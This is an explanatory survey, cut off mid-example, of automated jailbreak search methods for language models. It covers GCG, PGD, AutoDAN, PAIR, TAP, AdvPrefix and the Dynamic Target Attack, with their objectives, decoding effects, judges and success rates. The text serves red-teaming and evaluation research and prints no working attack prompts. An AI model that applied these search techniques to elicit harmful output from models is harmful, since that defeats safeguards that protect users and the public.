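# Adversarial Prompt Search Guided by a Language Model's Output Distribution

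## Adversarial prompts and what a search for them optimizes

An adversarial prompt is an input built to make a language model produce output that its developers trained it to refuse. A successful one is called a jailbreak. People find jailbreaks by trying phrasings by hand or by running programs that generate candidate prompts, test them and keep the best. Developers use both methods to look for weaknesses in their own models before release, a practice they call red teaming. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *HarmBench* that there is interest in automated searches because hand testing scales poorly.

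An automated search needs a score to rank candidate prompts. Early searches used the probability of one fixed reply. Later ones use a score based on the probabilities of all the replies the model might give. The two scores can rank the same prompts in opposite orders.

### From tokens to an output distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of these next-token probabilities:

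P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × P(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

If the first token of a three-token reply has probability 0.5, the second has probability 0.4 given the first, and the third has probability 0.9 given the first two, the reply has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probabilities of all possible replies to x make up the model's output distribution for that prompt. The probability that a reply begins with a certain phrase is the same kind of product, taken over only the tokens of that phrase.

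Turning the distribution into text requires a rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it gives one reply per prompt, the same on every run. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In the notation of Xiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Target Attack*, the model gives each token i a raw score fᵢ, and at temperature T the token's probability is

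exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T).

If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, their probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

The output distribution therefore depends on the settings as well as the model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 2 at temperature 0.8, the default in the Ollama software, and restricted each draw to the 40 most probable tokens. Such a restriction gives some replies a probability of exactly zero. Any measured rate of harmful replies holds only for the settings used to measure it.

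### Refusal training and access

Developers teach refusal mainly by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples or on ratings of the model's replies. According to Mazeika and colleagues, this often produces a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Refusal training moves probability in the output distribution from compliant replies to refusals. It can make a compliant reply extremely rare, but it cannot reduce the reply's probability to zero, because the exponentials in the temperature formula are always positive.

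An attacker changes only the prompt x, not the weights of the target model (the model under attack). The change is often an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that the search appends to the request and then alters piece by piece. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the best-known search with a fixed target output, works this way.

The attacker's access to the model limits what the search can compute. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would raise or lower some probability. With black-box access, the attacker sends prompts and sees only the replies, sometimes with token probabilities. Fu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Away from Refusal*, note that OpenAI's models typically return log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. When an interface returns no probabilities, they estimate them by sampling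 the first token many times at temperature 1 and counting how often each token appears. An attacker without gradients can also optimize the suffix on an open model and transfer it to the target, as Xiu and colleagues do in their black-box experiments.

### Judges and two standard test sets

A search that uses the whole distribution also needs a way to score replies. A judge is a model that scores whether a reply is harmful, or how harmful it is. The usual measure of results is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful.

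Two test sets recur in this literature, each with its own judge. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image. The text behaviors comprise 200 self-contained requests, 100 that come with a context passage and 100 that ask for copyrighted material. Their subjects include cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of the 510 for validation and forbid tuning on the rest. They generate one reply per prompt by greedy decoding and fix its length at 512 tokens, because they found that length alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under older phrase-matching measures. A fine-tuned Llama 2 13B model then gives a yes-or-no verdict, except on copyright, where the test is whether the protected text appears in the reply. A reply counts as a success if it exhibits the behavior or is a clear attempt at it, so code that does not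 run can still count.

StrongREJECT asks for more. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, collected 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, chosen so that a reader can check the answers against known facts. Their judge first decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling, as Nguyen and colleagues write it out, the score of a reply that does not refuse is

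(s + c − 2) / 8,

and a refusal scores 0. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625. Vague or incoherent compliance, with both ratings at 1, scores the same as a refusal. The judge exists as written instructions for a large model and as a small fine-tuned Gemma 2B.

Souly and colleagues compared judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the written-instruction version of StrongREJECT differed from the human score by 0.077 on average, the HarmBench classifier by 0.090, and a simple check for refusal phrases by 0.580. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges on a shared underlying model. StrongREJECT still did well, but came behind JADES, which splits each request into smaller criteria and scores those. Every judge makes errors, and a search that maximizes a judge's score will also find replies that the judge scores too highly.

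### Two objectives

The older objective is a fixed affirmative target: a preset compliant opening r, typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The search looks for

the x that maximizes P(r|x).

The newer objective is expected harm, the average harm score h(y) of the model's replies, weighted by their probabilities:

the x that maximizes E[h(y)] = Σ P(y|x) h(y), summed over all replies y.

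Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, set out both in essentially this form. They also show what the second amounts to when the judge is calibrated, meaning that its score equals the probability that the reply is harmful: of all replies scored 0.7, seven in ten really are. In that case h(y) = P(harmful|y, x), and

Σ P(y|x) P(harmful|y, x) = P(harmful|x),

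by the ordinary rule for adding up a probability over cases. Maximizing expected harm is then the same as maximizing the chance of a harmful reply. With a yes-or-no judge that makes no mistakes, the sum simply adds the probabilities of the harmful replies.

The identity fails for a judge that grades usefulness, such as StrongREJECT, because a score of 0.5 there means a half-useful answer, not a 50% chance of harm. Suppose one prompt always gets a reply that scores 0.4, while another gets a complete answer three times in ten and refusals otherwise. Expected harm is 0.4 for the first prompt and 0.3 for the second. But if success means a score above 0.5, the first prompt never succeeds, while the second succeeds 30% of the time.

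Maximizing the probability of a fixed target r is a special case of maximizing expected harm. If h gives 1 to any reply beginning with r and 0 to every other reply, expected harm equals P(r|x). A search with a fixed target therefore behaves as if replies were judged only on their first few words.

A toy example shows how much that matters. Let the model have four types of reply, and let the judge be correct and binary.

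| Type of reply | Harm score | Probability under prompt 1 | Probability under prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening, then refusal | 0 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Compliant opening, then harm | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Harm in the model's own words | 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Plain refusal | 0 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The compliant opening has probability 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60 under prompt 1 and 0.10 under prompt 2, so a search with the fixed target selects prompt 1. Expected harm is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 under prompt 1 and 0.35 under prompt 2, so a search on expected harm selects prompt 2, which is five times as likely to produce a harmful reply.

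A test with greedy decoding would not show the difference between the two prompts. If each type is a single reply and the harmful reply in the model's own words starts differently from the other three, greedy decoding under prompt 1 begins with the compliant opening (0.60). It then continues into the refusal, which follows that opening about 92% of the time. Under prompt 2 it gives the plain refusal, so both prompts fail.

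The pattern of prompt 1 occurs in practice. Geisler and colleagues show a suffix for Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, that gives the compliant opening a probability above 60%, after which the model completes the reply harmlessly. They call the fixed target inconsistent because a better value of the objective need not mean a stronger attack, so even a perfect optimizer can produce a failed attack. Testers who take that failure as evidence that the model is safe overestimate its robustness.

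The fixed target has lasted because it takes little compute. One pass through the model gives P(r|x), with no sampling and no judge, and white-box access gives its gradient. An attacker can't compute expected harm exactly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ replies of 100 tokens, and so has to estimate it by sampling a few replies, judging them and averaging the results. At the start of a search, when nearly every reply is a refusal, that average is nearly always zero, so the attacker can't use it to tell which change to the prompt would help. P(r|x) is also small at that stage, but it still varies measurably with each change.

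### What repeated sampling adds

Suppose a single reply to some prompt is harmful with probability p. It is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n independent replies are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them is harmful is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 5, the probability of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 0.30, for prompt 1 and 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 0.88, for prompt 2. Both prompts counted as failures under greedy decoding. ASR with n samples extends this measure to a test set. It is the share of requests for which the judge marks at least one of n sampled replies as harmful.

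For a single request, the prompt with the higher p is always better under the formula. The formula also gives the number of replies that a better prompt saves. Prompt 1 needs 30 replies to reach the 0.88 that prompt 2 reaches with five, so an attacker who can easily sample many replies may have little reason to keep looking for prompt 2.

Nguyen and colleagues give a starker case in which p = 0.01 and at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time, although no single attempt has become more effective. They add that the formula may not describe attacks that adapt from one attempt to the next, or requests of unequal difficulty. For example, if one request has p = 1 and another has p = 0, the average is 0.5. Putting that average into the formula with n = 5 gives 0.97, but the true ASR with five samples is 0.5. To get the correct ASR, one has to apply the formula to each request and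 then average the results.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) examined how large p is for models with refusal training when no one attacks them. They sent the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, unaltered, to five open-weight models and took one greedy reply and 10,000 samples at temperature 1 for each prompt. They counted a reply as harmful if StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge scored it at 0.75 or more. For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy reply was harmful on 1.6% of the prompts, and at least one of the 10,000 samples was harmful on 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the lowest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The order of the models also changed with the number of samples per prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B only until that number reached about 1,000.

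Some of that rise may come from judge errors, since each of the 10,000 replies is another chance for a false positive. Even so, the probability of a harmful reply to many plain requests seems to be small but not zero, and a search can try to increase it.

Counting such rare replies takes many samples. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they sample from a version of the model steered towards harmful output. They weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of p for the original model, and 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand.

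### How a distribution can guide the search

Methods that use more than a fixed reply use the model's output distribution in different ways. Xiu and colleagues use it to choose targets. Their search samples replies from the target model, takes the most harmful one as a temporary target, adjusts the suffix to make that reply more likely, and samples again. Geisler and colleagues score the distribution itself, using a few replies at each step to estimate how changing the prompt would alter expected harm. The method in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) can leave an existing attack's optimizer unchanged and repeatedly sample replies to the prompts it produces. The attacker then has to divide a fixed amount of computation between finding better prompts and sampling more replies.

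Fu and colleagues use only the distribution of the reply's first token. Refusals tend to begin with the same few words, so a prompt whose first-token probabilities lie far from that pattern is a promising candidate. They acknowledge that the model may depart from its usual refusal and still produce something irrelevant. *VERA* (2025) instead uses a distribution over prompts. It trains a model to generate adversarial prompts by sampling, giving high probability to those likely to draw harmful replies. After training, each new prompt takes one run of the generator and no further search.

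These methods have no common name. Geisler and colleagues call their objective "distributional", Beyer and colleagues write about "sampling-aware" attacks, and Xiu and colleagues use the term "dynamic target". "Distributional" is the least reliable of these labels because it has other meanings elsewhere. In *VERA* it refers to the distribution over prompts, and in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) it refers to the spread of success across different settings of one attack, such as its templates. "Distribution-conditioned" does not appear to be an established term, and none of these papers uses it to name its method.

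## Greedy Coordinate Gradient and other earlier searches

Most automated searches published in 2023 and 2024 maximized the probability of a fixed affirmative target. They differed mainly in how they chose the next change to the prompt. Some used gradients, while others used only token probabilities. Other searches from those years used the model's replies instead of a fixed target.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

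Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The search looks for the suffix tokens that minimize

L(x) = −log P(r|x),

where r is the fixed target. This is the cross-entropy loss on the target. A target with a probability of 0.18 has a loss of −ln 0.18, or about 1.71. A loss of zero would mean that the model always opens with r.

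Zou and colleagues decided against using a complete harmful answer as the target because a request has many suitable answers, some more probable under the model than the one the attacker wrote, and because a full answer fits only one request. A single-token target such as "Sure" is too loose, since a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" a likely first word. They therefore chose an opening that restates the request, and expected a model that began that way to go on to comply.

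The search itself is hard because tokens are discrete. A suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow 640,000 single-token swaps, too many to test at every step. GCG uses the gradient to make a shortlist:

1. Write each suffix token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the place of that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these vectors. It has one entry for every vocabulary token at every position.
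2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative entries.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random. Each one changes a single position to a token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 prompts, compute the exact loss of each, and adopt the prompt with the lowest.

The entry for a new token minus the entry for the current one estimates how much the swap would change the loss. If the new token's entry is −1.2 and the current token's is 0.3, the predicted change is −1.5. The search uses this estimate only to shortlist swaps, since step 4 uses the true loss. In the published pseudocode, the best swap of the batch replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, so the loss can go up between steps. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, or 256,000 evaluations, for one request.

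GCG needs white-box access to compute the gradient. Its only feedback is the loss on the target, and the optimization step doesn't involve generating or judging a reply.

Most of these parts existed before GCG. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also used gradients to shortlist tokens, but at each step it chose one position in advance and tested swaps only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of evaluations to make a model output an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings for Vicuna-7B and 57% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%, respectively.

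Greedy Coordinate Gradient was also used to search for universal suffixes, which work on many requests. The search summed the gradients and losses over 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On Llama 2, one such suffix succeeded on 84% of 100 requests it had not been optimized for, while suffixes optimized for a single request succeeded on 56%. Suffixes optimized on several open models also worked on commercial ones. When a request counted as a success if any of several suffixes worked, the success rate over 388 requests was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

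Success rates from this period call for some caution. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of phrases such as "I cannot" and "unethical", so a rambling or irrelevant reply can count as a success. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared this rule with the majority verdict of three expert annotators on 100 replies and found that it wrongly counted 23% of the harmless ones as jailbreaks.

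Transfer to commercial models looks much weaker now. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), since revised to include models released up to February 2026, optimized GCG suffixes on Qwen3.5-4B. The success rate was 77.9% on that model, but 16.0% on Claude Sonnet 4, 4.1% on Gemini 3 Flash and 0.0% on GPT-5 mini. Better training of the newer models may not explain the whole drop from earlier results, since Zou and colleagues optimized on several source models and pooled several suffixes. Switching on Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, cut GCG's success rate on that model to 30.5%. These rates average two judges' graded scores for the best of ten suffixes per request, so they are not strictly the shares of requests that succeeded.

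### Relaxing the tokens

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) keeps GCG's loss but replaces its optimizer with Projected Gradient Descent (PGD). PGD is a standard way of attacking image classifiers, where pixel values can change by tiny amounts. To use it on text, the paper lets each one-hot vector hold fractions that add up to 1. The model then receives a blend of tokens at each position, and the loss changes smoothly with the blend.

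After a gradient step, the fractions are usually no longer all non-negative with a sum of 1, so PGD projects them onto the nearest valid point. If three tokens have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05 after a step, the projection subtracts 0.15 from each and sets negative results to zero, which gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Tokens with little weight drop out, so the blend becomes sparse. A second projection is meant to limit how evenly the remaining weight is spread, as measured by the Gini index, 1 − Σpᵢ². The index is 0 for a single token and about 0.46 for the blend of 0.65 and 0.35.

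After each step, PGD turns the blend into a real prompt by taking the token with the largest weight at every position. It computes the exact loss of that prompt and keeps the best one found so far. This check is necessary because a blend can have a very low loss while the nearest real prompt does not. In one example on Falcon 7B Instruct, the projections cut the number of candidate tokens per position from about 65,000 to about ten, but the attack can still run for many steps without finding a better real prompt.

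Like GCG, PGD needs white-box access and uses the same feedback, but it is faster. On Vicuna 1.3 7B, PGD reached 87% success in 60 seconds per prompt, against 83% for GCG. It took about 28 steps a second, while GCG took one every three seconds. The PGD time is an average over 25 prompts attacked in parallel, and both success rates come from phrase matching.

### Fixed targets without gradients

A search can also test random changes instead of using the gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, started with a suffix of 25 tokens and changed a few adjacent tokens at a random position. They kept the change if it raised the log-probability that the reply would begin with a chosen token, such as "Sure". They allowed up to 10,000 trials and ten restarts. The search needs only this log-probability from each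 trial, so any interface that returns it is enough.

A long target can't be more probable than its first token, so making the first token likely is necessary but not sufficient for making the whole target likely. Andriushchenko and colleagues put the request inside a long handwritten template that also specifies the form of the reply. This probably reduces the risk that the reply starts with "Sure" and then continues with something else.

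The template makes it hard to tell how much the search contributed. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The template alone succeeded on every request for GPT-3.5 Turbo and on none for Llama-2-Chat-7B. Random search raised the success rate on Llama to 50%. The rate reached 100% only when they started the search for hard requests from suffixes that had worked on easier ones, which they call self-transfer. The 100% success rates they report for many models therefore come from a combination of techniques adapted to each model. The Claude models returned no log-probabilities, so the researchers could not run random search on them directly. Instead, they transferred prompts from other models or used an interface feature that let them write the start of the reply.

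*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm to produce readable prompts. GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, and a filter can catch them by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. AutoDAN starts from a known handwritten jailbreak and has a language model paraphrase it into a population of prompts. In each round, it keeps the best prompts unchanged, swaps sentences between the others, and paraphrases them again. A separate step scores each word by the average score of the prompts that contain it, then uses high-scoring words to replace their near-synonyms elsewhere.

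A prompt's score is log P(r|x), the same objective GCG uses. Liu and colleagues choose parents with probability proportional to the exponential of the score, which is P(r|x), so a prompt's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the probability it gives the target. A prompt that gives the target a probability of 0.06 is three times as likely to be chosen as one that gives it 0.02.

AutoDAN does not use gradients, but it needs the probability of every token in a reply that the attacker has written. An interface that reports only the most likely tokens in the model's own reply does not provide this, so AutoDAN usually needs an open model. Li and colleagues ran both AutoDAN and GCG on four models, and AutoDAN scored lower on all of them (for example, 27.7% against 58.2% on Llama 2 7B).

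### Attacker models that rewrite prompts

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the method of Chao and colleagues, needs only the text of the target model's replies. A second language model, the attacker, receives the request and instructions to find a prompt that works. It writes a candidate, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the prompt, reply and verdict are added to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker tries again. Chao and colleagues usually ran 30 such conversations in parallel with at most three attempts each, so the target answered no more than 90 prompts per request. With so few attempts per conversation, much of the search consists of trying different starting ideas.

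Chao and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests for Vicuna-13B, with an average of ten queries per success, while GCG succeeded on 56% with about 256,000. PAIR also succeeded on 48% of requests for GPT-4, but on only 4% for Llama 2 and none for Claude 2. Their judge, Llama Guard, missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human annotators recognized. Li and colleagues, using graded judges, later measured a 42.9% success rate for PAIR on Llama 2 7B. In that comparison, PAIR did better than GCG on Gemma-3-4B (96.8% against 80.6%) and worse on Qwen3.5-4B (47.0% against 77.9%).

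Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). The attacker writes several variants of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, then scores the target's replies to the rest. In the notation of *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which treats the first filter as a check that a variant is still about the original request, the next set of prompts is

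Sₜ₊₁ = the W highest-scoring prompts among the variants of Sₜ that are on topic,

where the score runs from 0 to 10 and 10 ends the search. With W = 2 and three variants per prompt, a round produces six candidates. If two of them have drifted off topic, the target answers four, and the best two survive.

Of the two additions, branching mainly raises the success rate, while pruning mainly reduces the number of queries. On GPT-4 Turbo, success fell from 84% to 48% when Mehrotra and colleagues allowed only one variant per prompt. Without pruning, success stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method, but the target received nearly twice as many prompts. The full method, TAP, succeeded on 90% of requests for GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for PAIR.

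Neither method favors a particular opening, so a harmful reply counts however it begins. The wording of a refusal also gives the attacker information that a single number would not. But both methods collect only one reply per prompt. In Chao and colleagues' experiments, the target answered at temperature 0, so a prompt that would draw a harmful answer in 30% of samples could receive the same verdict as one that never would.

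### An early search over sampled outputs

Some months before GCG, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, had already written the attacker's goal as an average over everything the model might produce. They looked for the prompt that minimizes the expected loss E[ℓ(R)] of an output R, and estimated it by averaging the loss over n sampled outputs. One of their losses comes from a classifier:

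ℓ(R) = −log g(R),

where g(R) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class, such as pictures of dogs. Another loss rewards text with high perplexity.

The method of Maus and colleagues needs only the model's outputs. An optimizer proposes points in a continuous space of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, and replaces each point with the nearest real token. The model then generates outputs from the resulting prompt, and their average loss guides the next proposal. Maus and colleagues used the method to make an image generator draw the wrong object and to make Vicuna 13B produce irrelevant or incoherent text. They did not try to overcome refusals. Evaluation was already slow, as testing a single prompt with five samples could take several minutes.

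Their classifier loss resembles expected harm but can rank prompts differently, because it averages logarithms. Suppose the classifier assigns harm probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 to two outputs of one prompt, and 0.2 to both outputs of another. The first prompt has the higher average probability, 0.455 against 0.2, but the second has the lower, and so better, average loss, 1.61 against 2.36. The logarithm penalizes a prompt much more for a single output with a near-zero probability than expected harm does.

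| Search | Feedback | Access needed | Fixed target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Loss on the target and its gradient | White-box | Yes |
| PGD | Loss on the target and its gradient | White-box | Yes |
| Random search | Log-probability of one opening token | Token probabilities | Yes, one token |
| AutoDAN | Loss on the target | Probabilities for a reply the attacker chooses | Yes |
| PAIR | Text of the reply and a yes-or-no verdict | Replies | No |
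| TAP | Text of the reply and a score up to 10 | Replies | No |
| Maus and colleagues | Average loss over sampled outputs | Outputs | No |

### Faults of the fixed target

A model that complies with a request may still be unlikely to open with the attacker's chosen words. Since the target r is not a refusal, its probability splits into two factors:

P(r|x) = P(no refusal at the start|x) × P(r|no refusal at the start, x).

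Suppose a model normally starts its answers with a heading and uses r in only 2% of the replies that don't begin with a refusal. A prompt that avoids a refusal half the time then gives r a probability of 0.01, which is a loss of 4.6. Doubling either the 50% or the 2% lowers the loss by 0.69. The search can therefore lower the loss by changing how the model phrases its opening, without making compliance more likely. A later method, AdvPrefix, is designed to avoid this by choosing openings that suit the model.

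For the same reason, the loss barely rewards prompts that draw harmful replies with other openings. In Li and colleagues' tests on Gemma-3-4B, for example, AutoDAN and a variant of GCG that screens candidates with a small draft model both had a success rate of 71.8%. Their average losses were 5.740 and 0.661 respectively, which correspond to target probabilities of about 0.3% and 52%. AutoDAN's successful prompts seem to have mostly drawn replies that began differently from the target.

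An attack can also fail when the target is very probable. In the Gemma 1.1 7B case from Geisler and colleagues' REINFORCE paper, the target opening had a probability above 60%, which put GCG's loss at no more than about 0.51, but the reply was still harmless. An attack that maximized expected harm got a harmful reply from the same model. In the paper's wider tests, that change of objective roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B.

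Zou and colleagues had seen a related effect in their transfer experiments. During the first half of the optimization, the loss on the source models fell and success against other models rose. In the second half, the loss flattened and success against other models declined. Overfitting to the source models could explain this decline even if the target had no fault, so the Gemma case is clearer evidence.

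The loss is still informative. Li and colleagues' improved version of GCG had a lower loss and a higher success rate than the original on all five models they tested. But this relation can fail for a particular model or prompt, and researchers can't tell from the loss when it has. Geisler and colleagues add that developers will probably train future models against this opening first because it is so common in attacks. A model could then resist every search with a fixed target while its other harmful replies remained just as easy to elicit.

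### How well the gradient predicts a swap

GCG has a separate weakness in its optimizer, which would remain even if the objective were perfect. The gradient describes what happens when a token's embedding moves a very small distance. Replacing one token with another moves it all the way to a different point, so the change in loss is

ΔL = gᵢ − g_current + error,

where gᵢ is the gradient entry for the new token and the error tends to grow with the distance between the two embeddings.

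Li and colleagues measured how far this spoils the ranking. They optimized a suffix of just one token for 100 steps. Every ten steps, they took the 64 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and computed the actual loss after each swap, which gave 640 pairs of ranks. They compared the two rankings using the concordance correlation coefficient,

2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²),

where μ is a mean, σ² a variance and σₓᵧ the covariance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. When both lists contain the ranks 1 to 64, the means and variances match and the formula reduces to an ordinary rank correlation. The result was 0.044.

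This figure comes from one setting and covers only the order within the shortlist. The gradient could still be good at separating those 64 tokens from the tens of thousands it left out. But another of their experiments supports the finding with ordinary 20-token suffixes. On Llama 2, they changed GCG to favor the higher-ranked tokens on its shortlist and to skip suffixes it had already tested, which made up about 6% of evaluations. The loss only fell from 0.350 to 0.347, as one would expect if the order on the shortlist carried little information.

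To address this, Faster-GCG adds a penalty for tokens whose embeddings lie far from the current one. The penalty raised the coefficient to 0.285, and all the changes together lowered the loss on Llama 2 to 0.268. On that model, Faster-GCG with 32,000 evaluations per request succeeded about as often as GCG with 256,000 (66.0% against 65.5%), and took seven minutes instead of 49. The gain was smaller with equal budgets, where average success across the five models rose from 65.8% to 69.5%.

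## Dynamic targets drawn from the model's own replies

A faster optimizer helps little when the target opening tends to lead to a harmless reply. One fix is to keep a search like GCG but give it a better target text. The attacker can choose this text before the search starts or keep replacing it with the model's latest replies.

### AdvPrefix

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, first measured how much the usual opening contributed to GCG's failures. They ran GCG on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 and labeled 800 replies by hand. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Attacks with a lower final loss drew fewer refusals but more replies that were incomplete, off topic or unrealistic, so over 80% still failed. They then tested the opening without the optimizer by prefilling, which means writing the opening into the model's reply and letting the model continue.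 Prefilling makes the loss zero, but the success rate was not much higher.

The usual target opening, "Sure, here", is also unnatural for some models. Llama 3 tends to start with "Here", and changing the target to match lowered GCG's final loss and raised its success rate.

AdvPrefix therefore chooses openings for each model and request. It rates a candidate opening r by two measures. One is the prefilling success rate a(r), the share of continuations that a judge counts as harmful when the reply starts with r. The other is the probability of r under the starting prompt x₀. A weighted sum combines them:

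score(r) = 20 log a(r) + log P(r|x₀).

Halving a(r) lowers the score by 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9, about the same as making the opening a million times less probable. The chance of a harmful reply that begins with r is P(r|x) × P(harmful|r, x), so halving either factor has the same effect. The uneven weights still make sense, because the search can raise the first factor enormously but does not act directly on the second.

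The candidates come from "uncensored" models, which others have fine-tuned to stop refusing. The target model guides their choice of tokens so that the openings sound natural to it. After discarding openings that begin with a refusal, AdvPrefix samples 25 continuations of each remaining candidate and has a judge score them. GCG then minimizes

−log Σ P(r|x), summed over the chosen openings.

If four openings have probabilities of 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, the sum is 0.10 and the loss is 2.30. Raising any of these probabilities lowers the loss. No opening may begin with another, since the sum would then count some replies twice.

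Zhu and colleagues select the set of openings once, save it and reuse it throughout the search. Evaluating a hundred candidates would require 2,500 sampled continuations, and repeating that at each of GCG's 1,000 steps would be impractical. Both measures therefore describe the model's behavior before the suffix has changed it, so an opening that looked best at the start may not remain the best. Even so, prefilling success under a handwritten prompt correlated with the attack's final success rate.

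| Model | Usual opening | One chosen opening | Four chosen openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% (26.1%) | 24.0% (38.6%) | 26.0% (37.5%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% (16.4%) | 54.6% (69.7%) | 54.0% (70.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% (16.5%) | 45.0% (53.5%) | 60.0% (61.0%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% (9.5%) | 42.0% (51.0%) | 40.0% (53.3%) |

The table gives GCG's success rates with a 20-token suffix and, in parentheses, a 40-token suffix. The 50 requests come from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests released with GCG. On the three newer models, the longer suffix made little difference with the usual opening but raised success by 9 to 15 percentage points with a single chosen opening. Using four openings instead of one made a large difference only on Llama 3.1.

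The same judge chose the openings and scored the results, which could inflate the gains, but the relative improvements held under three other judges. Zhu and colleagues report that none of the replies contained materially harmful information beyond what is already on the internet. Geisler and colleagues later combined AdvPrefix with their search on expected harm.

### The Dynamic Target Attack

Xiu and colleagues choose targets during the search, from the target model's own replies. With the settings of their January 2026 version, a round of the Dynamic Target Attack goes as follows:

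1. Sample 30 replies to the current prompt at temperature 2.0.
2. Score each reply from 0 to 1 with a judge, and keep the first 20 tokens of the highest-scoring one as the target r*.
3. Adjust the suffix for ten steps to make r* more probable.
4. Discard r* and sample again with the new suffix.

The search runs for at most 20 rounds, or 200 steps. After each step, the model gives one test reply at temperature 0.7, and the search stops if the judge scores that reply above 0.9. A later version of the paper, titled *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, scores candidate replies on relevance, usefulness, refusal and coherence as well as harm.

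In each round, the search minimizes

−(1/k) log P(r*|x) + λR,

where k is the number of tokens in r* and R is a penalty on the suffix, weighted by λ. The penalty is meant to keep the suffix fluent and free of refusal phrases. As printed, the formula gives the refusal term a minus sign, which would reward such phrases, so this is probably a misprint. Like PGD, the optimizer adjusts a blend of tokens at each position.

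Suppose a round produces three replies, with openings of four tokens each:

| Reply | Judge's score | Probability of its opening |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| General remarks on the topic | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Partial answer | 0.70 | 0.05 |

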